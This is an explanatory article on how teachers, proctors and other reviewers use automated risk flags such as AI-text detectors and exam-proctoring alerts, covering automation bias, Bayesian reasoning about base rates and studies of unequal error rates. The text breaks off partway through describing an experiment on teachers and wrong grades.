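# How people use automated risk flags, and what the flags do to existing bias

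## What is an automated risk flag, and how does it reach the person who decides?

An automated risk flag is a notice from software that a person or case needs a closer look. The software calculates a risk score, a number that expresses how likely it is that, for example, a student cheated, police will rearrest a defendant, or a benefit claim is fraudulent. When the score passes a set level, the case goes to a reviewer, who decides what to do about it. The reviewer may be a teacher, an exam proctor, a judge, a caseworker or a detective. Schools, courts, welfare agencies and police forces use these systems largely because they have more cases than their staff have time to review. Most of the systems leave the final decision to a human, so what happens to the student or the defendant depends only partly on the software's accuracy.

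### From score to decision

In September 2025, Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old at a public high school in Maryland, handed in a piece about the music she listens to. According to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI*, her teacher sent her a screenshot from an AI detector, a program that estimates whether a text came from a system like ChatGPT. The screenshot showed a 30.76% probability that she had used AI. Ostovitz wrote back that the work was her own and asked the teacher to try a different detector. She got no reply, and the teacher lowered her grade. In mid-November her mother met the teacher, who said they had never seen the message. Her mother told NPR that after the meeting, the teacher no longer believed Ostovitz had used AI.

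The 30.76% was a score. Someone has to choose a threshold, the level above which a score counts as a reason to act, and a score above it raises a flag. Ostovitz's teacher either had a low threshold or had none. John Grady, who teaches literature at a high school outside Cleveland, sets his at 50%. He runs every essay through a detector called GPTZero, and when a score is above the threshold, he checks the revision history to see how long the student spent writing and how many edits they made. If the student spent little time and made few edits, he asks about it. He estimates that about three quarters of those who did use AI admit it, and those students rewrite the essay for less credit.

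Under Grady's rule, a score of 30.76% would not have raised a flag, but percentages from different detectors do not all measure the same thing. GPTZero gives the likelihood that a text is AI-generated, while Turnitin, a rival product, gives the share of the text that its software classifies as AI-written. Turnitin warns that its scores of 20% or lower are less reliable. A teacher who switches between the two tools and keeps the same threshold is unknowingly applying a different rule.

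Some systems attach a recommendation to the flag, such as "release" or "investigate". The decision is what the reviewer then does, and it is an override if it departs from the score or the recommendation. Grady treats a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof. Turnitin says on its website that a score should not be the sole basis for action against a student. Ostovitz says her teacher saw the score and imposed the penalty without taking any other step first.

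### Where flags are in use

AI-text detectors are among the newer of many tools that produce automated risk flags. Exam-proctoring software records candidates through their webcams and marks moments, such as a second face appearing in the room, for a proctor to review later. Dropout-warning systems combine attendance, grades and disciplinary records to list pupils who may leave school early, and counsellors work from those lists. Dropout flags are meant to bring pupils help, so a mistake has different consequences than it does when a flag suggests cheating.

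In criminal courts, bail scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit an offence if released, and sentencing scores estimate the chance of reoffending. The judge sees the score before ruling. Child-protection agencies such as the one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, give hotline staff a score for each report of abuse or neglect, and the staff decide whether to send an investigator. Benefit agencies score claims for signs of fraud and pass the highest-scoring ones to investigators, who can demand documents or stop payments. Face-recognition software compares a picture from a crime scene with a database and returns the closest matches for a detective to follow up or discard. Its score measures how similar two images are, not how likely it is that the person in the database committed the crime.

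### How widely schools use detectors

The best figures for American schools come from a survey of 806 teachers on the 2024–25 school year by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties organisation. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports that 43% regularly used a detector to check whether students' work was AI-generated, 27% had tried one but did not use one regularly, and 29% had never used one. More than a third of the teachers knew of a student at their school who had lost credit for proven AI cheating. Roughly one in seven knew of an accusation that staff could not prove or that turned out to be wrong, though such accusations may not have begun with a detector.

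Teachers use these tools because AI cheating is a real problem and few of them have a better option. Laird and colleagues report that 71% of teachers felt student AI use had added to the burden of working out whose work they were reading. In a separate survey from spring 2025, 74% of teachers named something related to cheating when asked for an AI dilemma they faced (Education Week, *How AI Suspicions Are Undermining Student-Teacher Relationships*, 2026). Altavena reviewed the guidance that most states have now issued and found few concrete strategies for preventing or detecting cheating (*As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help*, 2026).

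So practice varies between districts, and even between classrooms. Broward County in Florida is paying Turnitin more than $550,000 over three years and describes the tool as an aid to conversation and feedback, not grading. Ostovitz's district doesn't buy a detector and advises teachers against relying on them, but her teacher found one anyway. Scores also affect students before any teacher sees them. Ostovitz now runs her homework through several detectors and rewrites the sentences they flag, which she told NPR adds about half an hour to each assignment.

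### A queue built for three readers

Large classes often use scores to decide what staff will read at all. Argus, built at Purdue University for a C programming course, is a well-documented example. Racovan, May and colleagues (2026) report in *Argus* that the spring 2026 class produced 7,769 submissions and 381,748 intermediate saved versions of code, far more than the course staff could read.

Students in the course work on a university server that saves a copy of their code each time they compile it. Argus searches this history for features of C that the course has not taught and for habits of style that do not match the course's conventions. It weights each sign by how often staff saw it when they had language models do the assignments, and reduces the weight if much of the class shows the same sign. Argus also adds points if a student finishes in far less time than the assignment normally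 takes, or adds a burst of at least 30 new lines at 15 or more lines a minute, which looks like pasting. A web page lists students by total score, highest first.

Three members of staff independently reviewed the top 300 students in the ranking, plus anyone in the top 150 on a single assignment, and then met to agree. Each spent about eight hours on it. Reviewing the median student took a minute and a half, compared with ten minutes or more for reading the raw files without the tool. At ten minutes each, reading the files of all 584 students who sat the first midterm would have taken one person about 97 hours. The threshold was a place in the ranking, chosen to fit the hours available, so some students would have been reviewed even if nobody had cheated.

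The staff upheld the suspicion against 267 students, 45.7% of the class. They found too little evidence against only four of the 150 highest scorers. Some of those four had copied text from the assignment sheet, which looked like a burst, and others used features the course hadn't taught so consistently that earlier programming experience was the more likely explanation.

That rate of agreement is high, but the reviewers worked from the ranking, so their verdicts are not an independent check on it. Scores from before students had capable AI tools are better evidence. Argus gave the spring 2022 class an average score of 0.5, compared with 11.9 in 2026, which suggests that ordinary student code seldom scores high. The students with upheld cases also did worse on supervised written exams, averaging 61.9% against 73.5% for the rest. This is consistent with their not having learned the material,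 though weak students might both score lower and rely on AI more. Racovan and colleagues describe Argus as a triage tool and insist that a high score is never evidence of misconduct.

### How much the design leaves to the reviewer

A reviewer who sees only a percentage, like the one in Ostovitz's screenshot, can believe or doubt it but has nothing to examine. Argus shows each suspicious line where it appears in the code, with a chart of when the student wrote it, so a reviewer can see why the score is high and find the innocent explanation if there is one.

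Other systems propose an action, and the proposal may carry legal weight. In Kentucky, a 2011 law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, though judges could depart from it. In still other systems, the software makes the decision itself. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system issue fraud findings, many without any employee reading the file.

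*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) notes, based on earlier research, that people tend to rely too heavily on a machine more often when it gives a specific instruction than when it only supports their own analysis. They also do so more often when it doesn't show how confident it is in each case.

Even systems with a human reviewer make some decisions automatically. Nobody on the Purdue staff looked at the students who fell below both cut-offs, so the score alone determined the outcome for those students, which was favourable.

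### When following a flag is a mistake

Over-reliance means giving a flag or score more weight than its accuracy and the other evidence justify. Under-reliance means giving it less weight than its accuracy justifies. Carrie Cofer, an English teacher in Cleveland, put a chapter of her own doctoral dissertation into GPTZero, which rated it around 90% AI-written. That is a fair reason for caution. But one chapter isn't enough to show how often the tool is right, so we can't tell from it whether ignoring every later score would be under-reliance.

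Both terms describe how a reviewer used the available information, not how the case turned out. Suppose that 90 of every 100 flags are correct (a precision of 90%) and that the reviewer has no other information for telling the correct flags from the wrong ones. A reviewer who accepts all 100 is right 90 times. One who dismisses ten at random, to avoid looking credulous, is right only 82 times on average. The first reviewer accepted ten wrong flags but still made the best use of the available information. By the same reasoning, a teacher who penalises a student on a score alone, when the revision history was easy to check, has over-relied on the flag even if the student later confesses. It also matters what following a flag involves, since 90% precision may be ample reason to ask a student some questions but too little to fail one.

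Automation bias is the narrower tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking other available evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues apply the term only when contrary evidence is within reach. A pilot who obeys a wrong navigation instruction shows the bias if the instruments visibly disagree, but not if nothing contradicts the instruction. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. They distinguish biased people who never look at the contrary evidence, which is a kind of negligence, from those who see it and still defer to the machine.

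The idea comes from research on cockpits. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students flew a simple simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the same research, gives the details. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that each required a button press. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to press. The researchers warned this half that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

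The aid gave no prompt on six events. Students who had the aid missed 41% of these, while students without it missed 3%. Failing to act because the machine raised no alert is an error of omission. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed it 65% of the time, which is an error of commission. The experiment is clear evidence of over-reliance because the students knew the instruments were always right, so they had no good reason to follow the aid instead. They also estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was 94%, so blind faith in the aid does not explain their errors.

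Skitka reports that students with the aid did better across all 100 events, with about 89 correct responses to 84 for students without it. The abstract of the 1999 paper states that people without the aid outperformed people with it, but that is true only of the six events the aid missed. An aid can raise overall performance and still lead people to make errors they would hardly ever make alone.

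Trained pilots made the same kind of mistake. In a simulator test described by Aviation Today (2000), nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire alert, then said in a questionnaire that such an alert was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire. They broke a rule they knew, which suggests that warnings on a detector's website may not prevent this mistake either.

The 65% cannot be applied to classrooms, because no teacher has a gauge that is always right, but the same two kinds of error can occur there. A teacher makes the first by accepting a suspicious essay because the detector gave it a low score, and the second by penalising a flagged essay even though its revision history shows hours of drafting.

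Reviewers usually already have an opinion about the case, which the description so far has ignored. Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking, noticing or weighing evidence in ways that favour an existing belief, and it occurs with or without automated tools. Its counterpart in the use of scores is selective adherence, which means following a score when it agrees with what one already believes and discounting it when it does not. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) introduced the term and applies it to officials who adopt an algorithm's advice when it matches a stereotype. A teacher who accepts half of all flags may look sensibly sceptical and yet be accepting the ones about students they already distrusted.

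The belief can also come before the score. *Mapping Instructors' Attitudes Towards Cheating with AI* (Mohammadi, Keramati and Rismanchian, 2026) examines a sample of 2,000 posts and comments from an online forum for professors and finds that some use detectors for triage. One wrote that two detectors had marked a piece of work as AI-written, and that "the cheating jumps off the page even without the detector." The professor may have been right, and a trained reader and a detector that agree are better evidence than either alone. But if the professor would have ignored two low scores, the detectors did not affect the decision.

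## How much should a flag change a reviewer's mind?

Calling a reviewer over-reliant requires some standard for how far the flag should have moved them. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It is simplest to use with odds, which set the chance that a suspicion is true against the chance that it is false. If students cheat in one exam session out of five, the odds of cheating in any given session are 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

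odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a flag appears in guilty cases than in innocent ones. If flags are equally common in both, the ratio is 1 and a flag should not change the reviewer's mind.

### Ten thousand exam sessions

Suppose a university runs 10,000 remote exam sessions, and students cheat in 200 of them (2%). The proctoring software flags 90% of the sessions with cheating and 1% of the 9,800 honest ones. That gives 180 correct flags and 98 wrong ones, so the precision is 180 out of 278, or about 65%.

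Calculating with odds gives the same answer. The odds before the flag are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 1%, which is 90. Multiplying them gives odds of 90 to 49 after the flag, a probability of 65%.

The flag has raised the chance of misconduct from 2% to 65%, so ignoring it would be a serious mistake. But about a third of flagged students are honest. The software flags only 1% of honest students, and a reviewer who mistakes this for the share of flagged students who are honest may conclude that a flagged student is 99% likely to be guilty.

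Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. Here is the same software in three universities, each with 10,000 sessions:

| Sessions with misconduct | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |
| 2% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 0.2% | 18 | 100 | 15% |

At the third university, a reviewer who believes every flag will be wrong more than four times in five. This is a problem for fixed rules, because a cut-off that is safe in a course where cheating is common can be reckless in one where it is rare. In *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*, Moorhouse and Jia (2026) report that some universities set a score above which disciplinary action may follow.

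### Where the starting odds come from

Reviewers seldom know the base rate, and the available estimates vary widely. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) cites a review of surveys in which 29.9% of students admitted cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7% during it. *Increase in AI-generated text in higher education dissertations from 2020 to 2025* (Ison) puts AI use in dissertations at 2.3% in 2020 and 20.4% in 2025. Few students in 2020 had a tool that could write a dissertation, so the 2.3% is probably mostly measurement error.

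Sometimes the base rate is so high that a good detector's flags are nearly all correct. For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and Goel ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used AI. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of them still had at least one essay that GPTZero classified as mainly AI-written. In the three cycles up to 2022, when almost nobody could have used ChatGPT, the highest figure was 1.4%. If the error rate has stayed at that level, no more than about one in 40 of the applicants flagged in 2025 was innocent.

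A reviewer may also know things about the student, such as how they write in class, and these belong in the starting odds. Two reviewers who start from different odds should finish at different odds, even if they agree completely about the software.

### How strong is a flag from an AI-text detector?

Vendors mostly advertise accuracy. Trinity College's *AI Detection Tools* lists claimed accuracies of 98% for Turnitin and 99% for GPTZero and Originality. A reviewer can't work out the likelihood ratio from accuracy alone, because it counts missed cheats and wrongly flagged honest students together. In the 10,000-session example, software that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate.

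The false positive rate is more useful, and vendors advertise rates below 1%. Turnitin made that claim at launch but later raised the figure. According to Trinity College, the company no longer gives an exact one.

Independent tests of the leading commercial products mostly support the claim. The cleanest tests use text from before ChatGPT, which is almost certainly human. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero's strictest setting flagged at most 0.3% of the pre-2023 admissions essays in any year. Pangram, a rival product, flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). In *Synthetic Sources* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts, though a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of 1.5%.

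Topaz and Bahl describe a similar result from Van Vlasselaer, Van Droogenbroeck and Spruyt (2026), who ran four detectors on 160 papers of known origin. The papers were split equally into four groups: human-written, AI-generated, a mixture of the two, and mixtures with the AI-written parts disguised as student writing. False positives were rare, and one tool did well even on the disguised papers. This is a clear improvement on 2023, when Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested fourteen detectors and found overall accuracy below 80%. Van Vlasselaer and colleagues still concluded that detectors "should not be used as sole evidence in high-stakes decision-making."

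That caution is justified even when the false positive rate is low, partly because the rate depends on the setting. When Isley and colleagues also counted essays that GPTZero labelled as mixed, or labelled with less confidence, the share of old essays flagged rose to between 1% and 1.6%. Errors also add up over repeated checks. Each applicant wrote five essays, so under the looser setting between 4.7% and 6.8% of these almost certainly innocent applicants had at least one flag. Ardito (2023), in *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments*, calculates that an honest student who hands in 70 pieces of work over a degree has a 50.5% chance of at least one false flag if the rate is 1%. The calculation assumes that errors are random. If the same students are repeatedly flagged in error, fewer students get a false flag, but those who do get several.

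The choice of detector matters much more than the setting. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts by non-native English speakers from a professional editing service. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rate ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector that relies only on how predictable each word is. The well-known Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2%. These are research tools, used without tuning, so the results don't carry over to Turnitin or GPTZero. They do matter for a teacher who uses whatever free detector a search turns up, since a flag from a tool that flags everything has a likelihood ratio of 1.

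A detector's accuracy also depends on the kind of writing, and many tests use published abstracts instead of schoolwork. *Trusting AI to Detect AI* covers 13 detectors and more than 280,000 pieces of real student work, and finds that the detectors perform acceptably on long theses but fail systematically on short coursework and on code. MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026) summarises a test on 192 texts in which Originality was right 69% of the time and Turnitin 61%. Both did poorly on texts that were part human and part AI, which are common in classes.

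A detector can miss most AI text and still give strong evidence when it does raise a flag. Pangram caught only 20% of the abstracts that one new language model had rewritten, but it flagged just 0.02% of human abstracts, so the likelihood ratio for a flag is about 1,000. If the true false positive rate is 0.11%, the top of the margin of error, the ratio is still about 180. The lack of a flag gives the reviewer almost no information here, because 80% of the AI rewrites and nearly all the human abstracts went unflagged.

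### Evidence of what?

All these ratios compare text that AI wrote or helped write with text written without AI. But a teacher usually wants to know whether the student broke a rule, and many rules allow some help from AI.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues tested this difference in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–15 and half from 2023–25, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to make several versions of each. For the lightest edit, they gave Gemini only the abstract and told it to improve the prose and make it sound more human. For the heaviest, Gemini wrote a new abstract from the article. They then scored every version with Pangram and GPTZero, counting a score of 0.5 or more as a flag.

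Neither detector flagged any of the unedited abstracts from 2013–15, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023–25 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. These flags may be correct, because the authors could have used AI themselves. Pangram's rate was 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. It flagged none of the older theology abstracts, so the field's style alone is unlikely to explain the higher rate, and AI use probably accounts for many of the flags. But Karr and colleagues found that scores rise with the share of long and academic words, so some of the recent flags could be errors.

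Pangram flagged 80.1% of the lightly edited versions from 2023–25, and GPTZero flagged 48.5%. For the abstracts that the model wrote from scratch, the figures were 97.3% and 85.1%. Suppose a teacher is sure that a student used AI but doesn't know whether it polished the student's essay or wrote the whole thing. For that question, Pangram's likelihood ratio is 97.3 divided by 80.1, or about 1.2. If the teacher initially considers both equally likely, a Pangram flag should raise the chance that AI wrote the whole essay only from 50% to 55%. GPTZero's ratio is about 1.75, so its flag would raise the chance to 64%.

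The comparison probably overstates the problem for students who only correct their grammar, since the light edit was a general rewrite of the prose. It may understate the problem where students try to evade detection. Karr and colleagues ran the AI versions through Undetectable AI, a "humaniser" that rewrites text to get past detectors, and Pangram and GPTZero then flagged no more than about 4% of them. So Pangram is over 20 times more likely to flag a student who openly polished their own work than one who disguised an AI-written essay. Ardito predicted something like this in 2023 with two imaginary students, one who refines her own draft with AI and another who generates an essay and changes a few words. The new data suggest that changing a few words may not be enough to evade detection, but that running the essay through a cheap humaniser is.

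A likelihood ratio therefore always depends on which innocent explanation the reviewer has in mind. The same is true of evidence from exam scores. In spring 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, gave a class of 86 students a take-home midterm. The average was 96 out of 100, although his earlier and easier midterms had averaged between 65 and 80. He then announced a supervised final. Twenty-seven students dropped the course or skipped the final, and the other 59 averaged about 49. Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI on the midterm. Others suggested that exam nerves or a harder final could explain the drop, or pointed out that scores near 100 can only fall.

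Topaz and Bahl tested these innocent explanations on the published scores of the 59 students. Nerves and a harder paper should lower everyone's score but leave the strong students mostly ahead of the weak ones. The correlation between the two exams would then be about 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. The actual correlation was 0.06. Topaz and Bahl also simulated hundreds of classes under each explanation, and almost none resembled the real class as long as both exams measured much the same ability.

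That is strong evidence against nerves and difficulty as explanations, but it doesn't prove cheating. In simulations where nobody cheated but the final tested completely unrelated skills, up to 41% of the classes matched the real one. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the scores whether the final tested unrelated skills or many students used AI. It is more useful to know that the same instructor wrote both exams for one course, and that many midterms contained the same convoluted proof, which ChatGPT also produced when Serrano gave it the question.

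Even if the whole class's scores proved widespread cheating, they wouldn't identify who cheated. Topaz and Bahl's statistical model can assign each student a probability of belonging to the group whose two scores are unrelated. Those probabilities average 96.5%, so they are high for nearly everyone. Topaz and Bahl decline to publish them because a ranked list would look like evidence about individuals. Serrano cancelled the midterm for the whole class, which didn't require him to know who had cheated.

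### When a second sign adds little

Reviewers usually examine a flagged case themselves. A teacher might reread a flagged essay and notice that the prose is oddly smooth. If the detector flagged the essay for that smoothness, the teacher has mostly noticed the same thing again, even though it feels like a second piece of evidence.

Bayes' rule handles this by using how often the second sign appears among cases that already have a flag. Applied to essays, the earlier numbers give 180 correct flags and 98 wrong ones. If 90% of AI-written essays have smooth prose, compared with 30% of honest ones, smoothness on its own has a likelihood ratio of 3. A teacher who sees smooth prose in a flagged essay and multiplies the odds by 3 would go from 65% to 85% sure that it is AI-written.

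But the honest essays that drew a flag are smoother than most honest essays, which is largely why they drew it. Suppose 88 of those 98 are smooth, along with 171 of the 180 AI-written ones. Then 66% of the smooth, flagged essays (171 of 259) are AI-written. Finding on a reread that the essay is smooth should therefore raise the teacher's estimate by only one percentage point. A teacher who now feels 85% sure has counted the smoothness twice, once through the flag and once through the reread.

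A revision history is better evidence because the detector didn't use it. Suppose a sudden paste of the whole text is ten times more common among AI users than among honest students, whether or not their work is flagged. Finding one raises the chance that the student used AI from 65% to about 95%. A record that is ten times more common among honest students, such as hours of steady drafting, lowers the chance from 65% to about 16%. Detectors can't supply this kind of check. The University of Kentucky's *AI Detectors* points out that a plagiarism checker can show the text that a student may have copied, while an AI detector has only its statistical estimate.

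A reader's own judgement is weak evidence of whether an essay is AI-written. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each for how likely they were to be AI-written. GPTZero had classified half the essays as AI. Of the essays that officers leaned towards calling AI, 67.8% were in that half, a likelihood ratio of about 2. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. Because GPTZero's classifications were used as the answer key, the experiment measured how often the officers agreed with a detector. It can't show how much their opinion would add once the detector had raised a flag.

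Running a second detector, as Ailsa Ostovitz asked her teacher to do, has the same weakness if both tools make the same mistakes. The best-known example comes from a 2023 study by Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, which Liang's *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) retells. They ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays. If their mistakes had been independent, all seven would have flagged the same essay in about three cases. They did so in 18, so a student who wrote one of those essays could have faced seven matching flags, all wrong. The 18 essays scored especially low on perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict the wording, which is probably why every detector flagged them.

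Newer detectors may share fewer mistakes. Pangram and GPTZero agreed moderately well on the abstracts that Karr and colleagues tested, but partly because both were right. A better test of shared mistakes is whether two detectors' scores rise and fall together among texts that are all human, or all AI. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran this test on Czech texts in *Different Time, Different Language* and found only weak correlations between a commercial detector and several they had built. A second detector can therefore add evidence if it works differently from the first, but teachers have little way of knowing whether it does.

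### The same flag for different students

The 2023 study is better known for its comparison between groups. The same seven detectors had an average false positive rate of 5.1% on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The likelihood ratio of a flag could therefore be at most about 1.6 for the TOEFL writers and almost 20 for the Americans, and only if the detectors caught every AI-written essay. At those ratios, if one student in five in each group uses AI, a flag means a 29% chance of AI use for a TOEFL writer and an 83% chance for an American. A teacher who treats the two flags alike is making a mistake about at least one of the students, even if the teacher has no prejudice.

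Those numbers are now out of date. Al Ali and colleagues found a smaller gap when they ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. They found no consistent bias against non-native writers on Czech essays. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which the 2023 study didn't test, responded that its error rates differed between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. The TOEFL essays were shorter than that. The same paper says the evidence that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI is so far anecdotal.

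The admissions essays are the most reassuring evidence because they come from real applications and run 250 to 500 words each. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than American ones. In 2025 it flagged 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of American ones. With equal false positive rates, the likely explanation is that more international applicants used AI. A difference in flag rates between groups doesn't by itself show that the software is biased.

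Whether a flag is weaker evidence against a non-native writer depends on the detector and the length of the text, and institutions don't always check. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* reports that the ombudsman for universities in England and Wales partly upheld one student's complaint after finding that the university had never considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

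In exam proctoring, the clearest evidence of unequal errors concerns skin colour. For *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022), Yoder-Himes and colleagues examined Respondus Monitor's reports on students in four science courses at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020, and used photographs to group the students by skin tone. The 41 students with darker skin received an average of 6.07 flags per exam, compared with 1.91 for the 187 with medium skin and 1.19 for the 129 with lighter skin. Much of the difference came from the software failing to detect a face. It registered darker-skinned students as missing from the frame 4.79 times per exam, compared with 0.83 times for lighter-skinned students. Black students also had significantly higher priority scores than white students, which put them nearer the top of the instructor's review list. Women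 with darker skin fared worst, though there were only 24 of them.

Most of the extra flags on darker-skinned students were false. To check whether these students cheated more, the researchers watched the 298 exam videos that were still available. They saw possible cheating in 12, none of which showed a Black student. They found no significant differences between the groups in noise or movement. Darker-skinned students were slightly more often lit from behind or from the side, but the difference was probably too small to explain the gap in flags. A flag on a darker-skinned student should therefore have changed an instructor's mind less.

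The 12 videos also give a rough idea of how informative the priority scores were overall. Eight of the 12 students had a low score, meaning the instructor may not need to review the video. The other four (33%) had a medium or high score, compared with 18% of all the students, so the likelihood ratio is about 2. At the observed base rate of 4%, a medium or high score would raise the chance of visible cheating to only about 7%. Twelve cases are too few for a precise figure, and a camera misses some cheating, but a ratio of about 2 is far below the 90 in the worked example.

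## Do teachers and exam reviewers catch flags and scores that are wrong?

A wrong flag does little harm if the reviewer sees that it is wrong and dismisses it. Exam boards and software companies count on this when they describe a flag as a prompt for human review. Ordinary records can't show how often reviewers catch wrong flags, because in most real cases nobody learns whether the flag was right. Researchers have therefore planted errors and recorded how reviewers responded, using fake cheating alerts in a real exam and wrong grades on a sample of student work.

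### Fake alerts in a real exam

The Duolingo English Test is a high-stakes language exam that people take remotely, on camera. After each session, a proctor reviews the recording. Software also analyses the test taker's typing rhythm, such as how long they press each key and pause between keys. It raises an alert when the rhythm suggests copy-typing, or transcribing a text from somewhere else instead of composing it. About 1% of honest test takers set off an alert. Duolingo tells its proctors to treat an alert as a lead and search the recording for independent evidence of cheating before they accept or reject the alert.

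In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), who all work for Duolingo, tested whether proctors catch fake alerts by planting some among the real ones. They randomly chose 170 sessions that had set off no copy-typing alert and in which proctors had found no misconduct. They attached an alert to each session and put it into the normal review queue without telling the proctors. The test takers already had their certified scores, which the experiment could not affect.

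In this first study, in January and February 2025, proctors rejected 50% of the fake alerts. In the other half of cases, they upheld an accusation against someone an earlier review had cleared. The alert probably caused most of these mistakes, but perhaps not all, because a second proctor will sometimes object to something the first let pass. Belzak and colleagues had no comparison group of sessions that went through a second review without an alert.

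The guidelines at the time may have made matters worse. They listed signs that could support an alert, including unusual body movements, irregular eye movements and irregular typing, which is what the software measures. A proctor who upheld an alert after noticing hesitant typing was counting the same evidence twice, much like a teacher who rereads a flagged essay and takes its smoothness as confirmation.

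In March 2025 Duolingo took typing patterns off the list and added the presence of an external resource. It also told proctors not to uphold an alert if they saw no suspicious behaviour. Belzak and colleagues repeated the experiment in July with 170 new sessions, and this time proctors rejected 71% of the fake alerts. The new guidelines may not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers compared two periods five months apart instead of randomly assigning guidelines to proctors. The test's content had also changed in between.

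Under the new guidelines, proctors also rejected more of the genuine alerts (those the software had actually raised), 13% rather than 9%. Belzak and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between false accusations and missed cheating. But they could not check which genuine alerts were correct, so there may have been no trade-off. If 18% of genuine alerts were false alarms, and proctors rejected these as often as they rejected the fakes but never rejected a correct alert, they would have rejected 9% of genuine alerts under the old guidelines (50% of 18%) and 13% under the new ones (71% of 18%), as they did. At the other extreme, if every genuine alert was correct, proctors let off four more cheats per 100 genuine alerts under the new guidelines.

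In the same example, proctors using the old guidelines would have upheld 91 of every 100 alerts, nine of them false. Using the new guidelines, they would have upheld 87, about five of them false. Review would therefore have cut the share of false alerts from 18% to 10% under the old guidelines and to 6% under the new ones.

Proctors may reject false alarms that the software raises itself even less often than they rejected the fake alerts. The fake alerts were attached to sessions with ordinary typing, which the software had given very low scores. Someone who types oddly enough to set off a false alarm may also look more suspicious on the recording.

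### Unequal protection by nationality

The proctors did not protect all test takers equally. Belzak and colleagues compared the three largest groups, counting Americans, Canadians and French people as Western:

| Test takers | Fake alerts rejected, original guidelines | Fake alerts rejected, revised guidelines | Test takers in each study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 68% | 87% | 25, then 30 |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% | 28, then 17 |
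| Indian | 40% | 58% | 15, then 19 |

Under the original guidelines, proctors wrongly upheld 82% of the fake alerts against Chinese test takers and 32% of those against Western ones. The groups were small, but a gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The software didn't cause it either, because the researchers added the alerts to sessions the software had passed. The gap must therefore come from how the proctors judged the recordings, or from something in the recordings that looked suspicious to them. In the Louisville proctoring study, by contrast, the unequal flags came largely from software that failed to detect darker-skinned faces.

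Under the revised guidelines, the gap between Western and Chinese test takers shrank from 50 percentage points to 16. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but the second study had only 17 Chinese test takers, so this is weak evidence of equal treatment. The gap between Western and Indian test takers barely changed, from 28 points to 29. Rejections rose significantly for Chinese test takers, while the increase for Western test takers was not significant (p = 0.10). Belzak and colleagues describe both increases as significant in their discussion.

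They suggest that a mismatch between proctors and test takers may be part of the cause. Only 13% of the proctors come from Asia, compared with 46% from the Americas and 24% from Europe. Earlier research at Duolingo found that the nationalities of both the proctor and the test taker affect who gets reported.

### A wrong grade from a colleague or a machine

In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave reviewers a much easier job than Duolingo's proctors, who had to search a recording and satisfy themselves that there was nothing in it. The researchers showed each of 1,339 working teachers in Greece a student exercise in the teacher's own subject. The exercise came with a list marking each of its five parts as correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of the teachers that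 a colleague had given the grade, and told the rest that an algorithmic grading system had.

They also varied the direction of the error. In the harsh condition, four of the five parts were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggested 5 was three points too low. In the lenient condition, only one part was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggested 5 was three points too high. Each teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved. The "grading fairness gap" is the distance between that grade and the fair one, in either direction. It would be 3 for a teacher who kept the suggested 5 and 0 for one who fully corrected it.

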